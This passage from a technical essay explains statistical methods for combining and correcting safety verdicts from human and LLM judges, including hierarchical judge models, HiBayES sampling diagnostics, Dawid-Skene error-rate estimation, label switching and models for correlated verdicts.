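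The method depends on the human scores measuring quality well. If humans miss a real strength in GPT-4o's answers and GPT-4o's scores reflect it, the regression will wrongly attribute the difference to self-preference. The regression also estimates each judge separately, with no partial pooling. This matters little with more than 5,000 answers per judge, but it would matter if the analyst split the data into many small harm categories.

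A judge might also choose its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If difficulty is the only cause, the judge should choose the replacement about as often. Llama 4 Scout gave its own inferior answers an average probability of 35 percent of being the better one, only 6.5 points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on the same dataset, the difference was −7.6 points, so it favoured the other models' wrong answers. On a different dataset, Gemma 2 9B gave its own inferior answers an average probability of 44 percent, 23 points more than it gave other models'.

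Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies in this way, including the one in *Beyond the Surface*. In their introduction, they attribute an average of 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference to uncertainty in the judge. In the abstract, they give the same number for a different quantity, so I would put more weight on the results for individual models.

### Human and LLM judges as two populations

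With several judges of each kind, Florence can ask whether LLM judges as a group score differently from people. Dubois and colleagues give each kind its own population:

judge effect ~ Normal(mean for that type, variance for that type)

Each person's effect then shrinks toward the human mean, and each LLM judge's effect toward the LLM mean. Only judges of the same type need to be exchangeable. The same approach could give raters from different demographic groups separate means.

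The type means are hard to interpret because the data alone can't determine their values. If we add 1 to the intercept and subtract 1 from both type means and every judge effect, φ and every predicted score stay the same. Adding 1 to the intercept and all the cutpoints also leaves every predicted score unchanged. These versions fit any data equally well, so only the priors distinguish them.

In *Skewed Score*, a narrow prior holds the first cutpoint close to −4. The prior standard deviation is 1 for the intercept and 3 for each type mean. Under these priors, the average of the two type means keeps a posterior standard deviation of at least 0.9, even with millions of scores. This shared uncertainty cancels in the difference between the two means, but their separate intervals could overlap widely even when the data clearly show that humans give higher scores. Florence should therefore calculate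 the difference in every posterior draw and report an interval for it. Judging whether the difference is large enough to matter also requires a range of practical equivalence.

The simulated panel has only three people and three LLM judges, which is too few to estimate how much judges of the same type vary. Even if Florence knew the exact effects of all three judges of one type, a standard 95 percent interval for their population's standard deviation would run from about half to six times the observed value. The small panel also limits how precisely she can compare the type means. If both populations have a standard deviation of 0.5, the estimated difference between the means has a standard error of about 0.4, however many answers each judge scores.

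Florence's LLM judges might also be too similar to represent LLM judges in general. The paper suggests she could use models from one family with different prompts. Three prompts for the same model may give nearly the same scores, and then the estimated spread would be too small for predicting how a model from another developer would score. Adding a level for the model family would help, but only if the panel included several families.

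### Judge-by-item terms and the sources of disagreement

So far, a strict judge is equally strict about everything on the logit scale. A judge-by-item term allows exceptions, such as a judge who is lenient in general but flags every mention of medication:

logit P(flag) = μ + a_j + b_i + d_ij

A single yes-or-no verdict from each judge on each item isn't enough to estimate d_ij, because an unexpected flag could be either that judge's particular reaction to the item or chance. Each of the 104 raters in the DICES dataset labelled each conversation once, so an analyst would have to group the conversations by topic and estimate judge-by-topic terms instead. With an LLM judge, the analyst can repeat the question or read the probability that the judge assigns to each verdict. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses these probabilities. It also multiplies the item effect by a slope for each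 judge, so that some judges respond more strongly than others to the same difference between items. This adds one parameter per judge, rather than one for every combination of judge and item.

In a simulation by Dubois and colleagues, two LLMs answer each of four questions 25 times, and every judge scores all the answers. One question receives high scores and another low ones, but the judge-by-question terms are close to zero, so the judges agree on which questions get better answers, even though some are stricter overall.

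Krippendorff's alpha, the agreement score from the first section, is nevertheless below zero. To find out why, Dubois and colleagues use the fitted model to simulate new scores:

1. Take one set of parameters from the posterior, simulate a score for every judge and answer, and calculate alpha.
2. Repeat this for many posterior draws, which gives a distribution of alpha instead of a single number.
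3. Subtract each judge's main effect from φ, simulate the scores again, and recalculate alpha.

After the third step, alpha is much higher, so most of the disagreement in this example comes from steady differences in strictness, which Florence could correct by adjusting the scores. If alpha had stayed low, she would have needed to look for noise or for judges who react differently to particular questions.

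The quality of this procedure depends on the model that generates the scores, and the model in *Skewed Score* has effects for the four questions but none for individual answers. If real judges agreed about which of the 25 answers to a question were best, the simulated judges would not reproduce that agreement, so the simulated alpha would be too low. The missing effects also matter for comparing LLM A with LLM B. When six judges score the same 50 answers from each LLM, each LLM has 300 scores but only 50 answers, and a model without answer effects treats those scores as independent.

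### Fitting the models with HiBayES

HiBayES is both the statistical framework that Luettgau and colleagues proposed and a software package from the UK AI Security Institute. The package reads logs from Inspect, the institute's evaluation tool, then prepares the data, fits one or more models, checks them and draws plots. According to the institute's *Statistical Models*, the built-in hierarchical models are for counts in nested groups, and the built-in ordered-logistic model has no hierarchy. An analyst who wants partially pooled effects for both judges and items must write a custom model, as the institute did for the two populations in *Skewed Score*. The institute's *Getting Started* warns that the package is unfinished and that users should expect bugs.

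Unlike the Beta model, crossed logistic models have no simple formula for a judge's posterior, so HiBayES uses Markov chain Monte Carlo. This method moves through the possible parameter values in small random steps and visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. After enough steps, the share of visits in which judge 1 is stricter than judge 2 approximates the posterior probability that judge 1 is stricter. HiBayES uses a version that uses the slope of the posterior to guide longer steps. By default, it runs four chains, discards the first 2,000 draws from each as warm-up, and keeps the next 2,000 to 4,000.

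The posterior is hard to sample when tau, the standard deviation of the judge effects, is small. With ten judges, reducing tau from 1 to 0.1 shrinks the volume available to their effects by a factor of ten billion. This gives the posterior the shape of a funnel, and the sampler reports a divergence when a step overshoots in the narrow neck. In Stan's *visual mcmc diagnostics*, a model of differences between schools produced 124 divergences even after the analyst had set the sampler to take smaller steps.

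The usual remedy is the non-centred form, which the previous section introduced as μ + tau × z. The sampler explores z, whose prior has the same width whatever the value of tau, so the funnel largely disappears. The non-centred form works best when each judge has few labels. If a judge has thousands, the data determine the judge's effect almost exactly, and any change in tau forces an opposite change in z, so the centred form may be more efficient.

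Two other diagnostics show whether the chains have run long enough. R-hat compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, and should be close to 1. At the package's default limit of 1.01, the standard deviation of the chain averages can be about 14 percent of the standard deviation within a chain. Successive draws in a chain resemble one another, so the effective sample size estimates how many independent draws would give the same precision. With 1,000 effective draws, the simulation error in a posterior mean is about 3 percent of the posterior standard deviation.

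Luettgau and colleagues suggest at least 4,000 effective draws, the UK AI Security Institute's *Checkers* sets a default minimum of 1,000, and NASA documentation for another program accepts 400. The Institute's package allows no divergences by default, although a sample configuration in *Getting Started* raises the limit to five. These thresholds are conventions, and a model that passes them can still be wrong, because they check only whether the sampler has explored the posterior properly.

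### Checking and comparing the fitted models

A posterior predictive check compares real data with data simulated from the fitted model. Its usefulness depends on which quantities the analyst compares. Suppose five judges each flag 20 percent of items, and the model has judge effects but no item effects. The model will reproduce each judge's flag rate, but it will predict that all five judges flag the same item only about once in 3,000 items. If all five actually flag the same item 5 percent of the time, the model needs item effects, and a plot of the overall flag rate would not reveal this.

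Leave-one-out comparison measures how well a model predicts each verdict from all the others. Refitting the model thousands of times would be slow, so the software approximates the result by reweighting the draws from the original fit. Each verdict has a diagnostic called Pareto k, which is large when a few draws carry most of the weight. HiBayES marks the check as failed if any value reaches 0.7, because the approximation is then unreliable.

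Dubois and colleagues used this method to compare their two-population model with a flat model that has no populations of judges. Their appendix reports that the two models performed similarly, as the researchers expected, having simulated the data without a hierarchical structure. They kept the hierarchical model to demonstrate its use, but advise choosing the simpler model when the two perform similarly, unless there is a good theoretical reason not to. *Skewed Score Analysis* instead states that the hierarchical model fits better. The appendix is more convincing because it explains why the models should perform similarly.

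A tie of this kind is weak evidence against partial pooling. When the analyst leaves out one score, the judge's other scores are still in the data and are usually enough to estimate that judge's strictness with either model. The population distribution matters most for judges with little or no data, so the analyst should test it by leaving out all of one judge's scores and predicting them from the remaining judges' scores. Florence's panel would allow only six such tests, three for each type of judge.

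## Estimating judges' error rates when the true labels are unknown

The judge effects in a regression measure strictness, and a strict judge may or may not be accurate. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates each judge's error rates from the panel's verdicts, without reference labels. Their data were anaesthetists' ratings of patients' health before surgery, and nobody had a set of correct ratings to compare them with.

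The Dawid-Skene model assumes that every item has a true class that nobody observes. With two classes, safe and unsafe, it has three parts:

- An item is unsafe with probability π (pi), the prevalence.
- If the item is unsafe, judge j flags it with a probability equal to that judge's sensitivity.
- If the item is safe, judge j flags it with a probability of 1 minus that judge's specificity.

Given an item's true class, the model treats the judges' errors as independent, which is wrong if they all struggle with the same items.

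### From three votes to a probability

Suppose first that we know the error rates. The prevalence is 20 percent, judges A and B flag an item, and judge C passes it.

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Verdict | Probability of verdict if unsafe | Probability of verdict if safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.60 | Unsafe | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.70 | Unsafe | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.80 | Safe | 0.10 | 0.80 |

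The probability that the item is unsafe and receives these three verdicts is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.0098. The probability that it is safe and receives them is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. The posterior probability that it is unsafe is 0.0098 / (0.0098 + 0.0768) = 0.11, even though a majority of the judges called it unsafe.

A and B raise many false alarms, so their two flags multiply the odds that the item is unsafe by only about four. C rarely misses an unsafe item, so C's pass divides the odds by eight. The low prevalence of unsafe items lowers the probability further, but at a prevalence of 50 percent it would still be only 34 percent.

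A developer who trains a filter on this item can use the 0.11 instead of rounding it to "safe". Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) compared these options in *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty*, using simulated data with 1,024 training items. Classifiers trained on the probabilities came much closer to the true coefficients than classifiers trained on the more probable class. Even sampling each label according to its probability worked better than rounding.

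### Estimating labels and error rates together

If we knew the true labels, we could count each judge's errors. If we knew the error rates, we could calculate the probability of each label, as in the example. Dawid and Skene knew neither, so they alternated between the two calculations, using a method called the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm:

1. Give every item a provisional label, for example by majority vote.
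2. Use these labels to estimate the prevalence and each judge's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Use Bayes' rule to recalculate the probability that each item is unsafe.
4. Return to step 2, counting an item with a probability of 0.64 as 0.64 of an unsafe item and 0.36 of a safe one. Stop when the estimates no longer change.

Suppose judges A, B and C label a very large set of items, and the analyst sees only their verdicts. The majority vote marks 34 percent of the items as unsafe, well above the true 20 percent. Measured against those labels, C has a sensitivity of only 75 percent, compared with 83 percent for A, because C is outvoted whenever A and B make the same mistake. At this point, an item that only C passes has a 64 percent probability of being unsafe. The second round of estimation lowers this to 54 percent and the third to 50 percent. The estimates converge slowly here, but they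 eventually approach the true error rates, and the item's probability approaches 11 percent.

The method works because accurate judges agree with others more often than chance would predict. A and B flag 47 and 37 percent of items, so if their verdicts were unrelated they would both flag 17.4 percent. They actually both flag 19.4 percent, an excess of 2.0 percentage points. The excess is 3.9 points for A and C, and also 3.9 points for B and C. Under the model, the excess for judges j and k is

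π × (1 − π) × d_j × d_k, where d = sensitivity + specificity − 1

The quantity d measures how well a judge separates the two classes. C's excess agreement with each of the other judges is twice their excess agreement with one another, so C's d must be twice theirs. The actual values are 0.70 for C and 0.35 for the others.

Estimating error rates without true labels requires at least three judges if all the items come from one population. Three judges' verdicts form eight possible patterns, which provide seven independent proportions, and the model has seven unknowns: the prevalence, three sensitivities and three specificities. Two judges provide only three independent proportions, which are too few to estimate five unknowns.

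The hidden class is whatever two-way division best explains the pattern of agreement, so it need not match a policy's definition of "unsafe". The model also assumes that whenever raters disagree, at least one of them is wrong. In the lynching-tree conversation from the first section, 61 raters chose "unsafe" and 35 chose "safe". If every rater had a sensitivity and specificity of 70 percent, those votes would multiply the odds of "unsafe" by almost four billion. This certainty depends on assuming that the conversation has one correct label and that the raters erred independently.

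### Priors on the error rates

EM returns only the best-fitting values, which can be implausibly extreme. If a judge saw three unsafe items and flagged all of them, its best-fitting sensitivity is 100 percent. The model would then treat any item that judge passed as certainly safe, no matter how many other judges had flagged it. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, point to estimates of exactly 0 or 1 in Dawid and Skene's original results and recommend a Bayesian version.

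Their default prior carries about as much weight as eight earlier items from each class, with 60 percent judged correctly. If we knew that the three items were unsafe, this prior would give the judge a sensitivity of (4.8 + 3) / (8 + 3), or 71 percent. With so few unsafe items, the estimate depends heavily on the prior, and the more optimistic one in Stan's *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models* would give 89 percent.

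Stan's sampler follows the slope of the posterior, and a class that can only be safe or unsafe has no slope. The program therefore adds up the two possibilities for each item:

P(verdicts on an item) = π × P(verdicts if unsafe) + (1 − π) × P(verdicts if safe)

For the item that A and B flagged, this probability is 0.0098 + 0.0768 = 0.0866. Multiplying these probabilities across items gives the likelihood of a candidate set of error rates. The analyst samples the rates from their posterior, applies Bayes' rule to the item in each draw, and averages the results, so the item's final probability includes uncertainty about the judges' error rates.

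Pullin and colleagues fitted this model to the original data, in which five anaesthetists rated 45 patients on a four-point scale and one of them rated every patient three times. For 40 patients, the model assigned nearly all the probability to one class. For one of the others, it assigned 60 percent to class 2 and 40 percent to class 1. Fitting the same model by optimisation instead of sampling led to similar conclusions but understated the uncertainty.

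### Populations of sensitivities and specificities

A hierarchical version estimates the priors from the panel, just as the second section did for flag rates. Each judge's two error rates come from two populations:

sensitivity_j ~ Beta(a₁, b₁) and specificity_j ~ Beta(a₀, b₀)

Pullin and colleagues describe the original Dawid-Skene model as the no-pooling extreme.

A judge's estimated sensitivity can depend heavily on the other judges even when that judge has labelled many items, because only unsafe items provide evidence about sensitivity. Suppose a judge has labelled 100 items, 5 of them unsafe, and the population distributions for sensitivity and specificity each carry as much weight as 20 items. The judge's own labels get 95 / 115, or 83 percent, of the weight in the specificity estimate but only 5 / 25, or 20 percent, in the sensitivity estimate. If the judge caught 2 of the 5 unsafe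 items and the population mean sensitivity is 80 percent, the estimated sensitivity is (16 + 2) / (20 + 5) = 72 percent. When the true labels are unknown, the judge's own labels provide even less evidence, because it is uncertain which items were unsafe.

Han and colleagues model judges' two error rates with a single joint population distribution, which allows the rates to be correlated. If judges differ mainly in strictness, those with low specificity will tend to have high sensitivity, so a judge's record on 95 safe items also provides some information about how that judge treats unsafe ones.

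Carpenter introduced hierarchical priors for this model in 2008. A Stan forum thread with the same title as his paper, *Multilevel Bayesian Models of Categorical Data Annotation* (2019), lists the four models he applied to five dentists' readings of 3,869 dental X-rays. Error rates were the same for everyone in one model, separate for each dentist in another, separate for each X-ray in a third, and dependent on both the dentist and the X-ray in the fourth.

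Pullin and colleagues fitted the unpooled model to the dentists' readings. They give the total number of teeth as 3,689, probably because two digits were swapped. Four dentists were highly accurate on healthy teeth but less accurate on decayed ones, while the fifth was much better at recognising decay than healthy teeth. On 789 teeth, only the fifth dentist reported decay. A majority vote would call all of those teeth healthy, whereas the model accounts for how often the fifth dentist reports decay in healthy teeth and how often the other four miss it. With only five dentists, partial pooling would have little data for estimating how much dentists vary.

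*A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Crowdsourced Relevance Coding* (Carpenter, 2011) applied the method to a much larger panel of 762 online workers, who judged whether documents were relevant to search topics. They supplied about 90,000 labels for 19,033 topic-document pairs, fewer than five per pair. Carpenter's version accepts any pattern of missing and repeated labels, whereas Dawid and Skene assumed that every judge rated every item. It also gives each topic its own prevalence and partially pools these across topics, which would suit a safety dataset with several harm categories.

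The workers' specificities varied much more than their sensitivities, so the model pooled the specificities less strongly. Of the 16 workers Carpenter plotted individually, the two with the most labels had given 7,438 and 3,255. One of them called everything relevant, and the other called everything irrelevant.

Such workers do not harm the model's labels once it has estimated their error rates. An LLM judge that flags everything has a sensitivity of 100 percent and a specificity of 0. It is equally likely to flag safe and unsafe items, so its flag doesn't change the odds that an item is unsafe. The same is true of any judge whose sensitivity equals 1 minus its specificity. A majority vote, however, would have counted all 7,438 labels from Carpenter's busiest worker.

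### Label switching

We can't tell from the verdicts alone which of the two classes is unsafe. If we swap the names of the classes in the three-judge example, the prevalence becomes 80 percent, the judges' sensitivities become 40, 30 and 20 percent, and their specificities become 25, 35 and 10 percent. Every pattern of verdicts is exactly as probable as before, but the item that only C passed now has an 89 percent probability of being unsafe.

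Statisticians call this ambiguity label switching, and it gives the posterior two peaks. If half of the sampler's chains settle on each peak, the item's average probability is 50 percent, a value that neither peak gives. R-hat, which compares the chains, would reveal the split, but it would look normal if every chain settled on the wrong peak.

In the swapped solution, all three judges are worse than chance, because their sensitivities are below 1 minus their specificities. Han and colleagues exclude such solutions by writing each judge's sensitivity as

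logit(sensitivity) = −logit(specificity) + log(1 + e^η)

The last term is positive for every value of η (eta), so sensitivity always exceeds 1 minus specificity. For a judge with a specificity of 80 percent, sensitivity can approach 20 percent but always stays above it. Sensitivity is 33 percent when η is 0 and 84 percent when η is 3.

Stan's guide uses a less rigid method, a prior that favours judges who beat chance. Carpenter started his Markov chains from a majority vote and allowed estimates of accuracy below chance. The estimates for a few workers were slightly below chance, which he attributed mostly to sampling error.

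Requiring every judge to beat chance can discard useful information. Suppose a software error reverses the verdicts of an excellent LLM judge, so that its sensitivity and specificity both seem to be 5 percent. Reversing the verdicts again would make them highly accurate, but the constrained model can only treat the judge as nearly random. An analyst who finds a judge's estimates close to the chance boundary should therefore check whether its verdicts have been reversed.

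### What a few reference labels add

Reference labels show which hidden class is which, provided they include items from each class. They also tie the classes to a chosen definition, such as a written safety policy. The EM procedure changes only in step 3, where items with reference labels keep those labels and the algorithm recalculates the rest. Carpenter's model combined 2,275 reference labels from the US standards institute NIST with 16,758 topic-document pairs that had none.

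A small reference set may leave a judge's sensitivity very uncertain. If 10 of 50 reference items are unsafe and a judge flags 9 of them, a flat prior gives a 95 percent interval from 59 to 98 percent. Verdicts on unlabelled items can narrow the interval, but only if the model's assumptions hold. Thousands of unlabelled items can outweigh 50 reference labels that contradict them. Comparing the judge's estimated error rates with and without the unlabelled items would show whether this has happened.

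### Correcting a flag rate for the judge's errors

Developers often have a single LLM judge and want to know what share of a system's outputs is unsafe, rather than which ones. The first section gave a formula for calculating prevalence from a flag rate, which statisticians call the Rogan-Gladen estimator. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 flags 30 percent of outputs, the estimate is

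(0.30 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.70 = 0.14

In 1,000 outputs, about 143 would be unsafe, and the judge would flag 129 of them. It would also flag 171 of the 857 safe ones, for a total of 300. More than half of the flags would be false alarms, so a small error in the specificity changes the estimated prevalence considerably. With a specificity of 0.75, the estimate would be 8 percent, and with 0.85 it would be 20 percent. Sensitivity matters less, since lowering it to 0.8 raises the estimate only to 17 percent.

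Suppose the analyst estimates the two error rates from a separate reference set, in which the LLM judge flagged 18 of 20 unsafe items and passed 64 of 80 safe ones. The judge then labels 10,000 new outputs and flags 3,000. If the analyst treats the error rates as exact, the 95 percent interval for prevalence runs from 13 to 16 percent. Including their uncertainty widens it to roughly 3 to 25 percent. Having the judge label another million outputs would hardly narrow this interval, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 80 safe reference items.

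A Bayesian analysis accounts for this uncertainty by calculating the prevalence separately for each posterior draw of the error rates. Estimating prevalence, sensitivity and specificity in one model also prevents impossible estimates. If the same judge flagged only 15 percent of outputs, fewer than the 20 percent expected from false alarms alone, the Rogan-Gladen estimate would be −7 percent. A joint model would instead put most of the posterior probability on a prevalence close to zero and a specificity above 0.8.

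### Limiting the judge's error rates with constraints

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates an AI system's failure rate from two random samples of its outputs. Humans and an LLM judge both label the small sample, and only the judge labels the large one. The method finds the failure rate and the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate (1 minus specificity) that make the labels in both samples most probable. For example, an output in the small sample that the human calls unsafe and the judge flags contributes failure rate × sensitivity to the likelihood. An output in the large sample that the judge flags contributes the flag-rate formula from the first section.

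The estimated failure rate can differ from the Rogan-Gladen estimate because a random human-labelled sample also provides direct evidence about the failure rate. Suppose the sample contains 100 outputs with the same counts as before, with 20 unsafe and 34 flagged by the judge. Of the 34 flagged outputs, 18 are unsafe, and of the 66 that the judge passed, 2 are unsafe. If the judge flags 30 percent of the large sample, the estimated failure rate is 0.30 × 18 / 34 + 0.70 × 2 / 66, or 18 percent, compared with 14 percent from Rogan-Gladen.

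Shen and colleagues then use the human-labelled sample to calculate a 75 percent credible interval for each of the judge's error rates, and they constrain the final estimates to those intervals. In this example, the sensitivity must lie between about 78 and 94 percent and the false positive rate between about 16 and 26 percent. The unconstrained estimates of 88 and 17 percent are already within these intervals, so the constraints change nothing. If the judge had flagged 26 percent of the large sample instead, the unconstrained false positive rate would have been just under 15 percent. Raising it to the lower limit of its interval would reduce the estimated failure rate from 16 percent to about 15 percent.

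The constraints make estimates less variable but bias them if a true error rate lies outside its interval. Shen and colleagues analysed this trade-off by fixing the judge's error rates at single, slightly wrong values. Collecting more data does not remove the resulting bias, so the constrained method has an advantage mainly when human labels are scarce. For a system that fails 5 percent of the time, an error of one percentage point in the assumed false positive rate causes 19 times as much bias as the same error in the assumed sensitivity.

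One experiment used SafeRLHF, a dataset of human safety labels, to estimate how often the language model Alpaca-7B gave unsafe answers, with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge. Over 1,000 repetitions, the constrained method's mean squared error was about 9 percent lower than that of the best existing methods. Another version divided the answers into three groups by the judge's confidence, estimated the unsafe rate in each group separately, and assigned more human labels to the less certain groups. This version reduced the error by more than 30 percent when human labels were scarce. In a second experiment, on a toxic-comment classifier's mistakes, the largest reductions were about 9 and 23 percent.

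These improvements are useful but modest. Squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of human labels, so a 9 percent reduction is like adding about 10 labels for every 100, and a 30 percent reduction is like adding about 43.

Low failure rates remain difficult to estimate. One simulation used a true failure rate of 1 percent, 25 human labels, and a judge that was 99 percent accurate on both classes. The root-mean-square error of the estimated failure rate was 12 percentage points. The average estimate was only 2 percent, so a few runs must have produced estimates that were far too high. With 100 human labels, the error was still almost 8 points. At this failure rate, a random sample of 25 outputs contains no failures 78 percent of the time and then provides no evidence about the judge's sensitivity.

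Shen and colleagues measure the accuracy of a single best estimate of a system's failure rate. The method doesn't certify that the rate is below a given limit, which would require an upper bound that holds with a stated probability. Their theory also doesn't cover the method as they use it, because they use the same human labels to set the constraints and to calculate the likelihood.

For the same reason, the constraints add no new information about the judge. A population of judges estimated from other data would add some. Shen and colleagues similarly suggest that future work could transfer a judge's error rates from tasks with many human labels to tasks with few. This would help only if the judge makes errors at similar rates on both.

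## Hard items and errors that judges share

The Dawid-Skene model multiplies the judges' probabilities together, which is correct only if their errors are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether an item is unsafe, one judge's verdict carries no further information about another's. The better judge from the first section has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent, so at a prevalence of 10 percent, one flag from it gives a 47 percent probability that the item is unsafe. If five such judges err independently and all flag the item, the probability is 99.97 percent. If four of them copy the first, their flags add no information and the probability is still 47 percent, but a model that assumes independence gives 99.97 percent.

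The damage is greater when the model also has to estimate the error rates. Five copies agree on every item, so the model fits best when all five are perfect. It estimates a sensitivity and specificity of 100 percent and a prevalence of 17 percent, which is the judges' flag rate. Adding two accurate, independent judges would help little, because the hidden class would still follow the five copies and the accurate judges' disagreements with the copies would count as errors. Labelling more items only narrows the posterior around these wrong values. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* warns of a similar effect in leaderboards that treat all judges as equally reliable.

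Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan write in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* that LLM judges often violate the independence assumption because they share data, architectures, prompts and ways of failing. Judges with nothing in common can violate it too, if some items are harder than others. Suppose five such judges each catch all of the easier half of unsafe items and 60 percent of the harder half, so each has a sensitivity of 80 percent. Under independence, all five would miss one unsafe item in 3,125 (0.2⁵), but they actually miss one in 195 (half of 0.4⁵). Out of 100,000 unsafe outputs, 512 would get past the whole panel instead of 32.

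### Item difficulty, discrimination and guessing

Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, the revised version of their paper from the previous section, give each item three parameters of its own. The probability that a judge labels an item correctly is

P(correct) = λ + (1 − λ) × logit⁻¹(δ × (α − β))

Here logit⁻¹ converts log-odds into a probability. The judge's ability, α (alpha), is the logit of sensitivity if the item is unsafe and of specificity if the item is safe. The item's difficulty is β (beta), its discrimination is δ (delta), and λ (lambda) is the probability of guessing the right answer. Setting β to 0, δ to 1 and λ to 0 for every item gives the Dawid-Skene model.

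A judge with ability α = 2 is right 88 percent of the time on an item with difficulty 0, discrimination 1 and no guessing. If the difficulty is 3, the judge is right 27 percent of the time. Raising the discrimination to 2 lowers this to 12 percent, because discrimination widens the gap in accuracy between judges whose ability is above the item's difficulty and those whose ability is below it. If the discrimination stays at 1 and the guessing parameter is 0.3, the judge is right 49 percent of the time on the item with difficulty 3. The model can therefore represent an item that most judges get wrong, which Dawid-Skene can do only by assuming that those judges are generally poor.

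Han and colleagues compared 18 versions of the model on the dentists' X-ray readings from the previous section and on online workers' judgments about whether one sentence implies another. Posterior predictive checks on the number of positive votes per rater and per item rejected plain Dawid-Skene. It has separate error rates for every rater, so it can match each rater's total, but it assumes that all decayed teeth are equally hard for a given rater to recognise. No version fitted the online workers' ratings well, so adding item effects solved only part of the problem.

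The difficulty of any single item also remains very uncertain. Each X-ray has five yes-or-no readings and up to three parameters, so the priors largely determine the estimates. If every judge passes an item, the verdicts can't be used to tell whether it is safe or is unsafe and very hard. The model assigns each item a single difficulty for all judges, so it can't describe an item that only one developer's models misread.

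### Repeated verdicts from one LLM judge

Asking one LLM judge about the same item ten times produces strongly dependent verdicts. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, account for this by giving each item its own probability of a positive verdict. For safety labels, this probability would vary around the judge's sensitivity if the item is unsafe and around 1 minus specificity if it is safe. With prevalence π, the number of flags k in N verdicts then follows

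k ~ π × BetaBinomial(N, s × sensitivity, s × (1 − sensitivity)) + (1 − π) × BetaBinomial(N, s × (1 − specificity), s × specificity)

where s = (1 − ρ) / ρ. The beta-binomial is the distribution from the second section that averages a binomial count over a Beta population, except that the population now consists of items. The parameter ρ (rho) is the correlation between two verdicts on the same item, given its true class. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes an ordinary mixture of two binomials, and as ρ approaches 1 all the verdicts on an item become identical.

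N correlated verdicts carry as much information as N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of ρ = 0.8, ten verdicts are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more verdicts can never raise that above 1.25. Suppose the judge from the start of this section flags an item ten times out of ten. If the verdicts were independent, those flags would multiply the odds of "unsafe" by about a billion. Under the beta-binomial model, they multiply the odds by about 13, which gives a probability of 59 percent, compared with 47 percent after a single flag.

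Zhang and Martinez tested the model on 52,500 verdicts from seven open-weight LLMs. The LLMs judged whether an answer to a reasoning question agreed with a reference answer, so the error rates may not carry over to safety labels. Each LLM judged two sets of questions under three prompts, giving 42 settings. On the set with roughly equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, which made ten verdicts worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. ρ was not clearly lower for larger models.

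The binomial model's 95 percent intervals for the false acceptance rate (the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts) missed the value from human labels in all 42 settings. The model also underestimated the sum of the two error rates in every setting, by a median of 31 percentage points. As with the five copies, it treated consistent verdicts as accurate ones.

The beta-binomial intervals contained the false acceptance rate in 19 of 21 settings on the balanced set and 12 of 21 on the harder set. Most of the misses on the harder set came from settings where the judge did no better than chance, a case the model rules out. But the intervals on the balanced set were 53 percentage points wide on average, compared with 4 for the binomial model. Intervals that wide leave the error rate largely unknown, which is accurate because ten near-identical verdicts can establish little about it.

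Estimating ρ also requires more verdicts per item. The binomial model needs three, but when ρ is unknown, four can still leave two solutions, and five are enough for almost all parameter values. Estimation is still difficult when ρ is high. In simulations with ten verdicts per item and ρ = 0.75, a version of the model fitted by maximum likelihood underestimated a total error rate of 25 percent by 10 percentage points, and its intervals contained the true value only 56 percent of the time. Many of the real judges were at least this correlated, so the good coverage on the balanced set may be partly due to the priors in the Bayesian version.

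In settings where the judge did better than chance, adding reference labels for 10 percent of items reduced the average error in estimated prevalence from 12 percentage points to 3. The labeled sample matched the true proportions of the two classes, so a simple random sample would probably do less well. The labels did not help the model identify which of the remaining items were positive, because one item's true class adds little evidence about another's.

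### Hidden causes common to several judges

A panel of different LLMs has a more complicated pattern of dependence, because some judges may share one bias and others another. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, model the panel's scores as the product of an item's true quality and of confounders, which are hidden causes that affect several judges at once. A preference for long answers is an example. The method has four steps:

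1. Calculate how strongly each pair of judges' scores are related after accounting for all the other judges.
2. Split these relations into direct links between particular judges and a broader pattern that a few hidden causes could produce.
3. Separate the hidden causes from one another.
4. Decide which cause is quality, and estimate each item's quality from the scores, giving more weight to the judges who depend on it most.

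One version, CARE-SVD, suits continuous scores and uses only relations between pairs of judges. The other, CARE-Tensor, suits yes-or-no labels. It sorts the judges into three groups whose errors are roughly independent of each other and uses three-way relations between the groups.

The fourth step needs an assumption that can't be derived from the scores. By default, CARE assumes that quality causes the strongest shared variation. If the judges reward length more consistently than they reward quality, CARE will mistake length for quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated items when the assumption is in doubt.

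CARE was tested on 12 datasets with panels of 11 to 20 fairly small LLMs. Two of them, CivilComments and PKU-SAFER, are close to safety classification. CivilComments contains toxic and harmless comments, and the task in PKU-SAFER is to pick the safer of two answers. The table gives the percentage of labels that each method got right. MACE is an older model that allows for judges who sometimes guess.

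| Method | CivilComments | PKU-SAFER |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 69.1 | 69.8 |
| Simple average of scores | 69.0 | 71.7 |
| Dawid-Skene | 73.5 | 54.8 |
| MACE | 73.2 | 73.5 |
| CARE-SVD | 77.8 | 69.0 |
| CARE-Tensor | 74.9 | 73.1 |

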